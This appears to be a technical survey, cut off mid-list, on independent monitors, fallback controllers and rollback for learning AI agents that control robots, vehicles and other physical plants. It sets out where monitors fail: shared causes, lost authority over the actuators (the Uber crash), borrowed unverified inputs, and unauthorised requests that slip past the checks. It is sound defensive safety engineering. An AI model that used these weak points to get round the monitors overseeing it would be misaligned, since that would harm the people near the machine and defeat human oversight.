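# Independent monitors and rollback mechanisms for learning AI agents that control physical systems

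## Learning controllers and what can be restored when they fail

A learning agent is an AI controller whose behaviour keeps changing, through training or adaptation, while it acts on a machine. The machine, which control engineers call the plant, may be a robot, a vehicle, a chemical reactor or the cooling system of a data centre. Because the agent changes, it can make mistakes that were absent when it was last tested, and these can cause physical damage. Engineers therefore add monitors, fallback controllers and checkpoints. A monitor is a process outside the agent that watches the plant or the agent and can trigger an intervention. A fallback controller is a simpler, more trusted controller that takes over when the monitor intervenes. Checkpoints are stored copies of software state, and rollback is a return to one of them or, where physics allows, to an earlier state of the plant. A computer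 can restore a program exactly from a stored copy, but physical changes are much harder to reverse, and a robot that has dropped and broken a glass cannot restore it.

### The control loop and the learning loop

A small rover with a camera and a laser range finder is driving along a corridor towards a crate. Its sensors measure the distance to the crate and the speed of the wheels ten times a second. The policy, a mapping from observations to actions, turns these measurements into a motor command. The motors (the actuators of this plant) carry out the command, the rover moves, and the sensors measure again. At time t, the policy π maps the observation o_t to the action a_t = π(o_t). The next state of the plant is x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t), where f represents the physics.

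Nobody can reprogram the plant's physical dynamics, f. A rover that travels at 1 metre per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs v²/2a = 0.5 metres to stop, plus another 0.1 metres if the braking command comes one cycle late. If the rover is 0.4 metres from the crate at that speed, it is still in the safe set, the states in which no safety limit is violated, but braking can no longer prevent a collision. It has left the recoverable region, the part of the safe set from which the fallback controller can keep the plant safe from then on.

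Many learning agents acquire their policy by reinforcement learning. After each action the agent receives a number called the reward. The rover, for example, might gain one point for every metre of progress and lose a hundred for a collision. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters (the weights, in a neural network) so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The usual goal is to maximise the expected value of the sum Σ γ^t r_t, where r_t is the reward at time t and the discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. This objective penalises collisions but does not forbid them, so a policy can score well overall while occasionally hitting a crate. The agent must also explore, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict well. To find a better way round the crate, it will sometimes have to try worse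 ones.

A developer can instead train the policy in advance, freeze it, and install it on the rover with exploration switched off. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) reports that most humanoid robots still work this way, and that a frozen policy becomes less suitable over time because rooms and tasks change, joints wear, and sensors drift. The paper describes an alternative with two nested loops. In the fast loop, which lasts milliseconds to seconds, the robot acts without changing anything it has learned. In the slow loop, which lasts hours to months, an update procedure uses the accumulated experience to revise the robot's policy, perception, memory, planning workflow, and software description of its body. Some learning agents separate the two loops less and adjust their weights every few steps of driving.

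At either pace, a test result describes the version tested. Suppose the rover makes a thousand approaches to the crate on Monday without a collision, and the agent updates its weights overnight. The policy that made those runs no longer drives the rover. The runs are still some evidence about the new policy, especially if the update was small, but it is hard to say how much, since a small change in weights can leave behaviour unchanged in most corridors and make it much worse in one. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that evaluation should follow the whole series of versions rather than one fixed checkpoint, and should count safety regressions. They found no benchmark designed to do this for humanoids.

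### Simplex: a way to survive bad upgrades

Changing the software that controls a running machine was a problem before deep learning. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) opens with factories that were afraid to make improvements. In one example, a research department had found a better sequence for a production process and demonstrated it on a pilot plant. The software change was minor, but the technician who wrote the control programs had left the company, and the last attempt to modify them had brought the process down and cost thousands of dollars, so the line manager did not want to try again.

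A common form of redundancy runs the same program on several computers and acts on the majority output. This protects against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the program. It also produces what Sha and colleagues called the upgrade paradox: upgrading a minority of the computers has no effect because the rest outvote them, while upgrading a majority lets any bug in the new version determine the output.

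They stopped comparing the controllers' outputs and checked the plant's state instead, because two controllers can issue quite different commands while both keep the plant within the same requirements. They divided the plant's states into operational states, mishap states (those that involve damage or injury) and the hazardous states in between. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap state. A controller that takes the plant out of its operational states has control taken away before it uses up that margin.

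This became the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts in current designs. A high-performance controller runs the system in normal operation but has no guarantee of safety. A safe controller, or fallback controller, handles situations that could become dangerous, typically by halting the system or using classical control techniques. A safety monitor decides which of the two drives the actuators. The switch to the fallback controller is called a takeover, and the switch back is called a handback. Nesti and colleagues built the architecture on a real rover with a camera and a laser scanner, and on a pendulum, and had to design a separate switching rule for each.

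The early evidence came from demonstrations. Sha and colleagues let audiences rewrite the software that balanced an inverted pendulum while it was running, and insert any bug they liked into the application program. They claim that control could improve but not degrade. With a second prototype, which used three computers, they extended the claim to hardware and system-software faults that stayed within one computer. Their report gives no count of attempts or failures. Three years later Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing that is closer to the factories in the anecdote.

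The best-known statement of the idea is Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, summarises its design as a switch between a high-assurance and a high-performance control subsystem. Sha classed the approach as forward recovery, which in fault tolerance means moving a system from a bad state to a new acceptable one, rather than returning it to an earlier saved state as backward recovery does. A Simplex takeover therefore undoes nothing that has already happened. It stops the rover, but leaves it closer to the crate than intended.

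### A learning agent as a stream of upgrades

The 1995 design replaced a controller in stages. The system created the new unit and fed it live inputs while its output was "monitored but not used", a practice now known as shadow mode. Once that output settled, the system switched the old unit off and the new one on. A learning agent that updates its weights during operation skips this trial stage. Each update puts a slightly different, untested controller into use, so an agent that updates once a second installs 3,600 of them in an hour.

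The check that Sha and colleagues proposed uses the plant's state and ignores the controller's internal state, so the safety argument never depended on the upgrade being a good one. It depends on the monitor being able to observe the plant's state and the fallback controller still being able to act on it. Later researchers could therefore put a neural network in the untrusted position without changing the logic. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues, 2018) allows for a neural network in that position and for upgrades to the untrusted controller while the system runs. Nesti and colleagues go further and list training a neural controller directly on the physical machine among the benefits of their architecture.

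The analogy with software upgrades is inexact in two ways. A factory that installs new software usually still has the old version, but a learning agent overwrites its weights as it trains, so the earlier version is lost unless someone saved a checkpoint. A learning agent also trains on the episodes in which the monitor intervenes, so each takeover can change how the agent later behaves, whereas ordinary control software stays the same after an interruption.

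### Three things to restore

If the monitor reacts too late and the rover hits the crate, any of three things may need to be restored: the plant's physical state, the state of the control computer (its operating system, drivers and running programs), or the agent's learned parameters and memory, including the stored experience it continues to train on. Each needs its own tools, and restoring one does not restore the others.

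When a learned policy drives a rover into a crate, someone can carry the rover back to the start of the corridor. If nothing broke, this returns the plant (the physical system being controlled) to its earlier state, or close to it. But the same policy still controls the rover, and given the same observations it is likely to drive into the crate again. Few plants can be restored even this easily. For example, nobody can return an overheated chemical batch to the state it was in an hour earlier.

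The control computer is easier to restore. In the design of Jagtap and colleagues, a watchdog (a hardware timer that fires unless working software keeps resetting it) restarts the whole computer after a fault, and the computer loads a fresh copy of all its software from read-only storage. During the restart, the actuators hold the last command they received. If the rover's restart takes two seconds and the last command was to drive at 1 metre per second, the rover travels two metres without a controller, and the restart does not undo that movement. Their design therefore admits only commands that are safe to hold through a restart.

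Restoring clean software also does not guarantee a sound policy. An agent that keeps what it learns must store its weights somewhere that survives a reboot, so the restarted computer will load the same bad weights. Nesti and colleagues mention a related tool, a hypervisor (a thin layer of software that runs beneath the operating systems and keeps them apart), which can shut down a misbehaving system and restore a trusted backup. This may not remove a faulty policy, depending on whether the backup contains the weights and how old they are.

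Finally, an engineer can restore the policy's weights exactly by loading Sunday's checkpoint, which passed that day's tests. This doesn't straighten the axle that the rover bent in the collision or restart a camera driver that crashed on impact. Sunday's policy learned to steer with a straight axle, so it can fit the damaged rover worse than the newer version did if that version had begun to adapt to the bend. Nguyen and colleagues treat the robot's body as part of the state that changes after deployment, and they find that current safeguards largely fail to account for it.

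### How much rollback exists in software agents

Researchers who study purely digital agents have run into a similar division. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works on agents that carry state from one task to the next. They distinguish three operations that go by the name of rollback:

- Internal-state rollback reverts a stored fact, or a decision about how to condense stored memories.
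- Workflow rollback compensates for a task of several steps that stopped partway.
- External-effect rollback undoes something already committed outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion.

Only 27 of the 435 works include any rollback mechanism, while 269 deal with retrieving stored state. None reports how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required.

The figure of 27 is uncertain, because when a second coder independently labelled a sample of the works, the two coders agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as involving rollback. The gap between 27 and 269 is still too large for such disagreement to explain. A more serious limit is that the corpus consists of work on language-model agents, with only a small part on embodied ones. The preprint categories that Ding and colleagues list cover artificial intelligence, language, machine learning and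 security, but not robotics or control, where one would look for work on Simplex. The count is therefore poor evidence about how well control engineers can recover a plant, but better evidence that the people who build persistent software agents have mostly not yet worked on recovery. Robot developers now borrow a good deal from that software.

The distinction between types of rollback applies to learning controllers better than the number does. Internal-state rollback corresponds roughly to restoring an agent's parameters and memory, and external-effect rollback to restoring the plant. Workflow rollback often offsets an earlier event with a new one, such as a refund, instead of restoring the earlier state. Ding and colleagues write that physical state "has no undo" for robots. They contrast a shop, which can sometimes refund a purchase, with a robot that knocks over a glass and can only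 limit the consequences. Their claim is about right for anything broken, spilled or burnt, but slightly too strong for a rover that someone can carry back down a corridor.

Restoring software can also cause new harm. An agent that resumes from a checkpoint may repeat its earlier requests in slightly different words, so that the outside service treats them as new and, for example, sends a payment twice. Similarly, a robot that dispenses medicine could give a second dose if its memory is restored to a point just before it gave the first.

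### The order of a recovery

A physical system keeps moving while its software restarts, so the sensible order is to detect the problem, take over, stabilise the plant, restore the software and hand back control. The rover's monitor detects that the distance to the crate is approaching the stopping distance. The fallback controller takes over the motors and brakes until the rover stands still, which contains the plant but does not restore it to an earlier state. Rebooting the computer or loading an older checkpoint makes sense only after that, because a two-second restart does no harm when the rover is at rest. Handback comes last, preferably after the restored policy has run for a while in shadow mode. It needs some care because, as Nesti and colleagues warn, alternating between two controllers can itself make a plant unstable.

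Some plants cannot stay still without active control. An inverted pendulum, for example, falls if its controller pauses. Jagtap and colleagues tested their restarts on an inverted pendulum and on a helicopter with three degrees of freedom. Such plants need stabilising for as long as they run, so any restart must finish within the time the plant stays safe on a single held command.

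## What makes a monitor independent

Every step of such a recovery relies on a monitor that still works after the agent has gone wrong. A monitor is independent of the agent only with respect to particular faults, those that can disable the agent and leave the monitor working. A fault that disables both is a common-cause failure. A monitor's independence therefore depends on what it shares with the agent. The table lists six things that the rover's monitor could have to itself, and each row adds one to those above it.

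| What the monitor has to itself | A fault it then survives | A fault that can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | After a bad update, the policy commands full speed towards a crate | The operating system freezes and stops both programs |
| Processor and operating system | The agent's training run uses up the memory and its computer freezes | The laser scanner reports a clear corridor to both |
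| Sensors | The agent's scanner reports a clear corridor | A loose battery cable cuts power to both |
| Power | The agent's computer loses power while the rover is rolling | Both use networks trained on images without glass doors |
| Training data | The policy drives at a glass door because its training images had none | The monitor detects the door, but its stop command has no effect on the motors |
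| Authority over the actuators | The agent keeps commanding full speed after the monitor has commanded a stop | The brakes are worn out |

Few machines have all six, and not every monitor needs them. Training data matters only if the monitor is itself a learned model, so it is irrelevant to a monitor that compares a measured distance with a stopping distance. Two copies of the same design also provide less independence than two different designs. A second scanner of the same design protects the rover if the first one breaks, but it does not help if that design cannot detect glass.

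### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose an agent makes a dangerous error once per 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 1% of errors. If the two fail independently, an error gets past the monitor once per 100,000 hours, or about once every eleven years of continuous running. Now suppose 5% of the agent's errors have a cause that also disables the monitor. In 100,000 hours the agent makes 100 errors. Five get past because the monitor is disabled, and about one of the other 95 gets past because the monitor misses it. The total is about six, or one every two years.

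In general, if λ is the rate of dangerous errors, p the chance that a working monitor misses one, and β the share of errors whose cause also disables the monitor, the rate of uncaught errors is

λ × [β + (1 − β) × p].

β comes from the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming proposed in the 1970s for redundant safety systems in nuclear plants. The functional-safety standard IEC 61508 includes a version of it. The model splits one channel's failure rate λ into a part (1 − β)λ that affects only that channel and a part βλ that disables all the channels together. It fits an agent and its monitor only loosely, because it was meant for channels that do the same job, whereas a monitor does a different job and matters only when the agent errs. But the main lesson still applies: once β is larger than p, shared causes account for most of the risk.

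With the numbers above, a monitor that misses a tenth as many of the errors without a shared cause lowers the rate only from about 6 to 5.1 in 100,000 hours. Cutting the proportion of errors with a shared cause from 5% to 1% lowers it to 2. A better agent may not help much either. If training removes nine tenths of the agent's errors but none of those with a shared cause, half of the remaining errors have a shared cause, and the rate is still about 5. These figures are invented, and β is hard to measure on a real machine because the events are so rare. An engineer can more easily look for what the agent and the monitor share, and remove some of it.

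### One processor, one board or two

The early Simplex designs ran the untrusted controller, the fallback controller and the switching logic on the same processor and operating system. As Jagtap and colleagues point out, this protects the plant only against faults in the untrusted controller's own logic. If the operating system fails, all three fail with it. Their own watchdog-restart design also uses a single processor, and it assumes that such faults can stop the fallback controller and the switching logic but never alter their logic or output. A stray write from the agent's program into the monitor's memory would violate that assumption.

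Running the monitor and the agent on the same processor is less attractive now than it was in the 1990s, because a learning agent's training uses memory and processor time in bursts. These bursts can make the monitor miss its deadline even when the agent's policy is sound.

Nesti and colleagues keep the agent and the monitor on one board but use a hypervisor to give each side its own processor cores, memory and ports. On their rover, the laser scanner and motors connect to the monitor's side, while the camera and Internet link connect to the agent's. The agent reads distances from a buffer it cannot write to and puts its speed and steering commands in a second buffer, which the monitor's side reads. If the agent crashes or an intruder takes it over, it has no direct route to the motors. On the pendulum, the monitor takes over if the state is dangerous or if no fresh command has arrived from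 the agent.

Nesti and colleagues tested the rover with a simulated attack in which an outside user doubled the speed that the neural network commanded. The rover finished its course, and the monitor's side of the board capped the speed whenever the rover neared a wall. This is better evidence for the speed limits than for the isolation, because the attack changed one multiplier and did not involve breaking out of the agent's side. They concede that it might not count as a proper cyber-attack.

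Separating the monitor from the agent adds delay. The pendulum's control task runs every 4 milliseconds, and a round trip through the agent's side, including the network's computation, took up to 3.98 milliseconds. The delay was negligible on the rover, which has a period of 100 milliseconds, but the monitor's side needed two processor cores instead of one.

The agent and the monitor can still share software and hardware. On the pendulum, the agent ran under Linux and the monitor under a small real-time operating system. On the rover, both ran the same release of Ubuntu Linux and the same robot middleware, although the monitor's copy had fewer services and no Internet access. A bug in that release could therefore stop both. The two sides also share a chip. Jagtap and colleagues warn that on most commercial multicore chips, a fault in a core with the highest privileges can upset the power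 and clock settings of the whole platform, and they conclude that full isolation requires two boards. A hypervisor lowers this risk by keeping the highest privileges away from the agent, but both sides then depend on the hypervisor.

The third option is dedicated hardware. *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* (Bak, Chivukula and colleagues, 2009) extended the Simplex guarantee to faults in the operating system and the microprocessor by running the fallback controller and the switching logic on a separate hardware unit. Bak and colleagues report that the design withstood faults they injected into the software controller and the operating system of an inverted pendulum. They also applied it to a cardiac pacemaker. In the thesis *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* (2009), Bak used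 model checking, an exhaustive search through the states of a formal model, to verify the switching logic for an industrial machine, and then generated a hardware description of that logic. Logic built as a circuit needs no operating system, so an operating system crash cannot stop it.

Separate hardware also makes recovery easier, because the fallback controller can keep steering the plant while the agent's computer restarts. With a single processor the fallback controller cannot do this, and Jagtap and colleagues note that for some plants no controller can then guarantee safety. A second set of components does add size, weight and power consumption, which is why Nesti and colleagues chose a hypervisor. That seems sensible for a small rover in a corridor, but the case for a second board is much stronger when the plant can injure people and cannot simply stop.

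### Different sensors and different training data

Putting the agent and the monitor on separate boards does not help if both act on the same wrong measurement. On the rover of Nesti and colleagues, both use the same three distances, which code on the monitor's side computes from a single scanner's data. If the scanner fails or that code has a bug, both could treat a blocked corridor as clear.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a Collins Aerospace demonstration in which a neural network estimates from camera images how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline. Three monitors estimate the same distance by other means. One integrates the velocity from GPS, another finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection, and the third integrates accelerations from inertial sensors. A selector uses the estimate with the highest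 confidence, and the aircraft slows or halts if it is likely to leave the safe part of the runway.

The engineers deliberately trained the network badly. In one case they gave it only morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and in another they trained it on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases to keep the aircraft safe. The gaps in the training images could not affect the monitors' estimates, because conventional algorithms produced them. These were demonstration runs and give no failure rate. The monitors are also not fully separate from the network or from each other. The vision monitor depends on camera images, as the network does. Its estimate resets the position used by the GPS monitor, and the inertial monitor starts from the better of the other two estimates. A misleading line on the tarmac could therefore affect all three monitors.

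Cofer raises the harder question of whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network they guard. They can for an aircraft on a runway, because GPS gives its position without having to interpret an image. But this is more difficult for a car on a street, which has to detect obstacles that aren't on any map.

### When the monitor uses the agent's outputs

For obstacles, one answer is to verify a much smaller task, which is detecting whether something is there without classifying it. A car's safety layer can do this by running a classical algorithm on laser-scanner data. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on such a detector. At distance x, the detector is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at least kx + b high, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The farther away an obstacle is, the taller it must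 be for the guarantee to hold. Engineers can use this guarantee to calculate the highest speed at which the car can still stop in time.

In Perception Simplex, the earlier version of this design, the safety layer used nothing from the car's learned system. If the learned detector missed an obstacle, the safety layer brought the car to a full stop. But because it had no lane information, it also stopped for objects beside the car's path. Synergistic Simplex gives the safety layer the lane boundaries that the learned system detects. The car now brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores the rest.

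Bansal and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator with ten runs for each case. They made the learned system miss an obstacle by replaying actions recorded on an empty road. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the learned system hit it in every run without a safety layer, and never with either version of the layer, Perception Simplex or Synergistic Simplex. When the obstacle was in the neighbouring lane, there were no collisions, but Perception Simplex completed only one run in ten, while Synergistic Simplex completed seven. This difference matters because operators are tempted to switch off a monitor that keeps stopping the car unnecessarily.

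The gain comes from letting the verified part use unverified information, which safety standards normally prohibit. Bansal and colleagues allow this only if the borrowed function is independent of the function that the safety layer guards, meaning that neither feeds into the other. Lane detection is independent of obstacle detection in this sense, but a preprocessing step that feeds the learned obstacle detector is not, because a fault in that step could corrupt both the detector and its backup.

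Their guarantee covers the case in which obstacle detection is the only thing that fails. If lane detection fails as well, the exchange makes matters worse. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault leads to a dangerous plan, f₂ the same for a missed obstacle, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault corrupts the safety layer. When both learned functions are faulty, the probability of a dangerous plan is:

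- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no safety layer
- f₁ with a safety layer that borrows nothing
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with a safety layer that borrows lane boundaries

Under the formula, the added risk can be large, although Bansal and colleagues call it marginal. With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, the three probabilities are 0.92, 0.20 and 0.56, so borrowing nearly triples the risk, from 0.20 under strict separation to 0.56. If f₃ is 1, the safety layer gives no protection in this case.

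How much this matters depends on how often the two functions fail together. The definition of independence looks too weak because it rules out a path from one function to the other, but not a common source behind both. In the experiment, a single end-to-end model produced both outputs from the same camera and laser data, so glare or an unfamiliar road surface could plausibly spoil both at once. The experiments do not show whether this happens, because they assumed correct lane detection and working sensors throughout. The design also assumes that obstacles stand still, although its guarantee extends to those moving away from the car.

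Sending information from the monitor to the agent is less risky. In the same design, the safety layer can send the learned planner the constraint its action violated and request a new action. It then checks the new action as strictly as the first and uses its own safe action if the check fails. In a separate simulation with a planner that could accept such constraints, the car completed 29 of 39 runs past an obstacle that would otherwise have forced a stop. A bad reply from the planner cannot weaken the check, though waiting for a reply past the last moment to brake could.

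### Authority over the brakes

On 18 March 2018 a test vehicle running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with factory-fitted emergency braking. According to the 2019 accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Uber had set the Volvo system to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the car had no rule for which should take priority if both sent braking commands.

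Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its classification of her kept changing and it did not predict her path correctly. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but a built-in one-second delay held back the braking. Uber had added the delay to avoid harsh reactions to false alarms. The human operator, who was meant to be the remaining safeguard, was looking at a phone. The investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety management as a contributing factor.

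By the standards of the table, the Volvo system was a fairly good monitor. Another company had written its code, it had its own sensors, and it could apply the brakes. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with the system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. A manufacturer's simulations of its own product deserve some caution, but these suggest that the system would probably have saved her life. Uber resolved a real conflict between the two systems by removing the monitor's authority, when it needed a rule that gave one system priority. The rover built by Nesti and colleagues avoids this conflict because only the monitor's side can command the motors, and it can reject the agent's requests.

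### Agents that call robot skills

The same arrangement works for robots whose agent plans in language. Such an agent may break an instruction to fetch a cup into steps and call a ready-made skill for each, such as navigating or grasping. Each call is a natural place for a monitor because it specifies the robot's next action before anything moves. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) puts a governance layer there. Each skill comes with a manifest that lists its preconditions, required permissions, risk level and recovery method. The layer first checks whether the robot may use the skill in its current environment. It then checks the details of the call and can allow it, refuse it, refer it to a human or modify it, for example by reducing the force and speed of a grasp when people are nearby. While the skill runs, a watcher checks for new violations, such as a person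 entering the workspace, and can trigger a pause or a recovery routine.

Qin and colleagues tested the design on a simulated arm with a mobile base, in 1,000 randomised trials. It blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions, against 59.5% for a simpler set of fixed rules. They also prove that no call can bypass the checks, assuming that the robot accepts commands only from the governance layer. On a real robot, someone would have to make sure that no maintenance port or debugging tool could send commands directly. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the checks judge every call correctly, and 17 of 507 unauthorised requests passed both checks.

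Two imitations of earlier filters, which check calls only in advance, blocked the same 96.2% but detected no violations that arose during execution. The full design detected 61.3% of those, and the robot carried on unsafely after 22.2% of violations, down from 100%. Checking a call in advance is therefore not enough. However, the 61.3% figure is very weak evidence about real robots, because the simulated watcher detects each violation with a probability that the experimenters set in advance, and the average setting was 60%.

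The watcher's weakest result was for cases in which a person came too close, of which it detected only 24.8%. By design, it responds to this signal only in the settings for workspaces shared with people. It would therefore not protect a person who walks into an area that the settings describe as empty, which is surely one of the cases a monitor should cover.

The robot recovered from 90.7% of injected failures, but that figure includes retries and other routines besides rollback. Attempts to roll the physical system back to an earlier safe state succeeded only 53.3% of the time, partly because some skills have nothing to reverse. Releasing an object and retracting the arm can contain a failed grasp, but it does not repair an object the arm has crushed.

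By the table's criteria, this kind of governance layer has its own code and authority over the robot's actions, but not necessarily its own processor, power supply or sensors. Its decisions depend on manifests that someone must write correctly. It can only check discrete calls, and a network that turns camera images directly into joint movements makes none. Qin and colleagues accept that very fast control loops need protection at a lower level. If the layer itself crashes, their design stops all actions. Stopping is a reasonable default for an arm at rest over an empty table, but it will make a balancing robot fall over.

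## Deciding when to take control away

A monitor with its own sensors and full authority over the brakes still needs a rule for when to intervene. Intervening too late leaves the fallback controller with a plant it can no longer save, while intervening too early means the agent is rarely in control. In Simplex designs, the monitor checks each action the agent proposes and takes control if the fallback controller could not keep the plant safe afterwards.

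### The recoverable region and the takeover rule

Let U be the set of unsafe states, such as those in which the rover touches a crate. The safe set is every other state. Let β be the fallback controller's policy, so that under fallback control the plant moves from state x to f(x, β(x)). Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the recoverable region R as the largest set of states with two properties:

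- R contains no unsafe state.
- The fallback controller never leaves R: if x is in R, so is f(x, β(x)).

If a fallback controller takes over while the plant is in R, the plant stays safe, because under that controller every step that starts in R also ends in R. Suppose the rover's fallback brakes at a constant rate b. At speed v and distance d from a crate, the rover is in R if d is at least its stopping distance, v²/(2b). Braking shortens both distances by the same amount, so the rover stays in R until it stops.

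The takeover rule follows from this definition. If the agent's next action could carry the plant to a state outside R, the fallback controller takes over before the action reaches the plant. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule over one control cycle. Its switching logic calculates every state the plant could reach by the end of the cycle and lets the action through only if all of them lie in R. Looking one cycle ahead is enough because the fallback controller can still take over at the next check. The check may intervene unnecessarily, but it must never pass an action that leads out of R. As in the original Simplex design, the argument requires no assumptions about the agent.

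A monitor should protect a set of safe states from which some action always keeps the system in that set. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap et al., 2022) defines the set as states from which some action leads to a state that violates no constraint. Read literally, this guarantees only one more safe step. A rover moving at 1 metre per second, 0.4 metres from a crate, satisfies the definition even though it can no longer stop in time.

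The size of R depends on what the fallback controller can do. Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, in which a neural network doses insulin for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The most the fallback can do is switch the pump off. It cannot remove insulin already given, so a state is recoverable only if blood glucose will stay above the lower safety limit of 4 millimoles per litre with the pump off. The fallback therefore has to take over before the neural network gives an excessive dose.

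### The rover at 2 metres per second

Let τ be the delay between the measurement that triggers a takeover and the moment the brakes act. It includes the age of the laser scan, the computation and the time the brakes take to engage. During this delay the agent's last command still drives the motors, and in the worst case that command is full acceleration, at a rate c. The takeover must then come at a distance of at least

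vτ + ½cτ² + (v + cτ)²/2b.

The first two terms are the distance covered during the delay, and the last is the braking distance from the higher speed. The table applies the formula to a rover that travels at 2 metres per second and can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared.

| Situation | Covered during the delay | Speed when braking starts | Braking distance | Takeover distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
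| No delay, braking at 2 m/s² | 0 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| 0.3 s delay, braking at 2 m/s² | 0.69 m | 2.6 m/s | 1.69 m | 2.38 m |
| 0.3 s delay, slippery floor, braking at 1 m/s² | 0.69 m | 2.6 m/s | 3.38 m | 4.07 m |

If the monitor triggers at 1 metre, without allowing for the delay, the rover hits the crate at about 2.35 metres per second, faster than it was travelling when the monitor triggered. With the threshold at 2.38 metres, the rover stops just in time on a normal floor but hits the crate at 1.8 metres per second on the slippery one.

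Phan and colleagues used a similar condition for a simulated rover with 32 distance sensors and a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. The shortest sensor reading had to be at least the braking distance plus 0.2 metres, plus another centimetre in case part of an obstacle stuck out undetected between two sensors. The monitor simulated each proposed action for a tenth of a second and checked whether the condition would still hold. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs. The condition has no term for worn brakes or a slippery floor, and it assumes the rover's position and speed are known exactly.

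### Regions computed in advance

The rover's recoverable region has a simple formula, but most plants' regions do not. Engineers usually have to compute a smaller region that they can prove is recoverable. One method uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls continually while the fallback controller runs. The plant then cannot leave the set of states where this quantity is below some level, so if that set contains no unsafe state, every state in it is recoverable. For a linear plant the set can be an ellipsoid, which a computer can check very quickly. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that the true region may be lopsided, so an ellipsoid can leave much of it out.

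Reachability analysis can describe more complicated shapes. It starts from a set of states, calculates a set that contains everything the plant could reach under the fallback controller, and repeats this until no new states appear. Each calculated set has to be slightly too large so that it doesn't miss any reachable state. For example, if the software encloses a curved set in a box, the next calculation treats the empty corners of the box as states the plant could be in. These errors accumulate, so the analysis may fail to prove that the fallback is safe in states where it is.

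Even an exact analysis can certify too small a region, because it covers only the states that the fallback controller reaches from the chosen starting states. Maderbacher and colleagues give the example of a plant with a single variable, x, which must stay between −3 and 8. From starting values between 0 and 1, the fallback reaches only values between −1 and 2, so the analysis certifies only those. If an agent tried to raise x to 4, the monitor would take control away while x was still far from its limit of 8.

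This design enlarges the certified region while the plant runs. When the agent proposes to go to 4, the software checks whether the fallback would be safe from there and, if so, extends the region to 4. From 6, the fallback would overshoot the limit, so the software searches for a short sequence of commands that leads back into the certified region and adds it to the fallback as a patch. After a second such repair, the region reaches 8. If the computer is too slow to finish a proof within the control cycle, the fallback takes over temporarily and the proof can run in the background. Enlarging the region during operation suits a learning agent, which may enter states that nobody expected during the original analysis.

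Jäger and colleagues do the computationally demanding analysis beforehand but divide it by operating conditions. For a robot that follows a path, these could include how sharply the path bends. At run time the monitor assembles the region that fits the current conditions, and it can choose between several fallback controllers. They tested the design in simulation and on a mobile robot whose main controller was a neural network trained to imitate another controller. They report that it kept the robot safe when they injected faults. A check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. A monitor with a deadline has to allow for the worst case, which here was almost 150 times the average.

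### Simulating the fallback forward

A monitor can also work without a stored region. For each proposed action, it predicts the next state, simulates the fallback controller from there, and allows the action only if the simulated plant stays safe. Hamilton and colleagues call this an implicit definition of the region, as opposed to an explicit one computed in advance. An implicit definition is easier to set up because nobody has to describe the region's shape, but it needs more computation in every cycle.

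The simulation must also run for long enough. After the 0.3-second delay, the rover in the table is travelling at 2.6 metres per second and takes 1.3 seconds to stop. A simulation that covers only the first second of braking ends after 1.6 metres, with the rover still moving. If the crate were 1.65 metres away when braking began, the simulation would show no collision, but the rover would hit the crate at 0.4 metres per second. The simulation should continue until the plant reaches a state in which it can safely remain, such as a standstill.

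If the state or the physics is uncertain, the monitor has to propagate a set of possible states, as in reachability analysis. Jäger and colleagues warn that it is hard to guarantee that this calculation will finish within the control cycle on a small embedded computer. Unless the design provides for late answers, they are as bad as wrong ones.

### Black-Box Simplex

The Black-Box Simplex architecture does provide for it. It also removes the requirement that engineers verify the fallback controller in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, keep a backup plan in storage at all times. The plan is a sequence of commands that the monitor has already checked. Each control cycle has four steps:

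1. The agent proposes one command.
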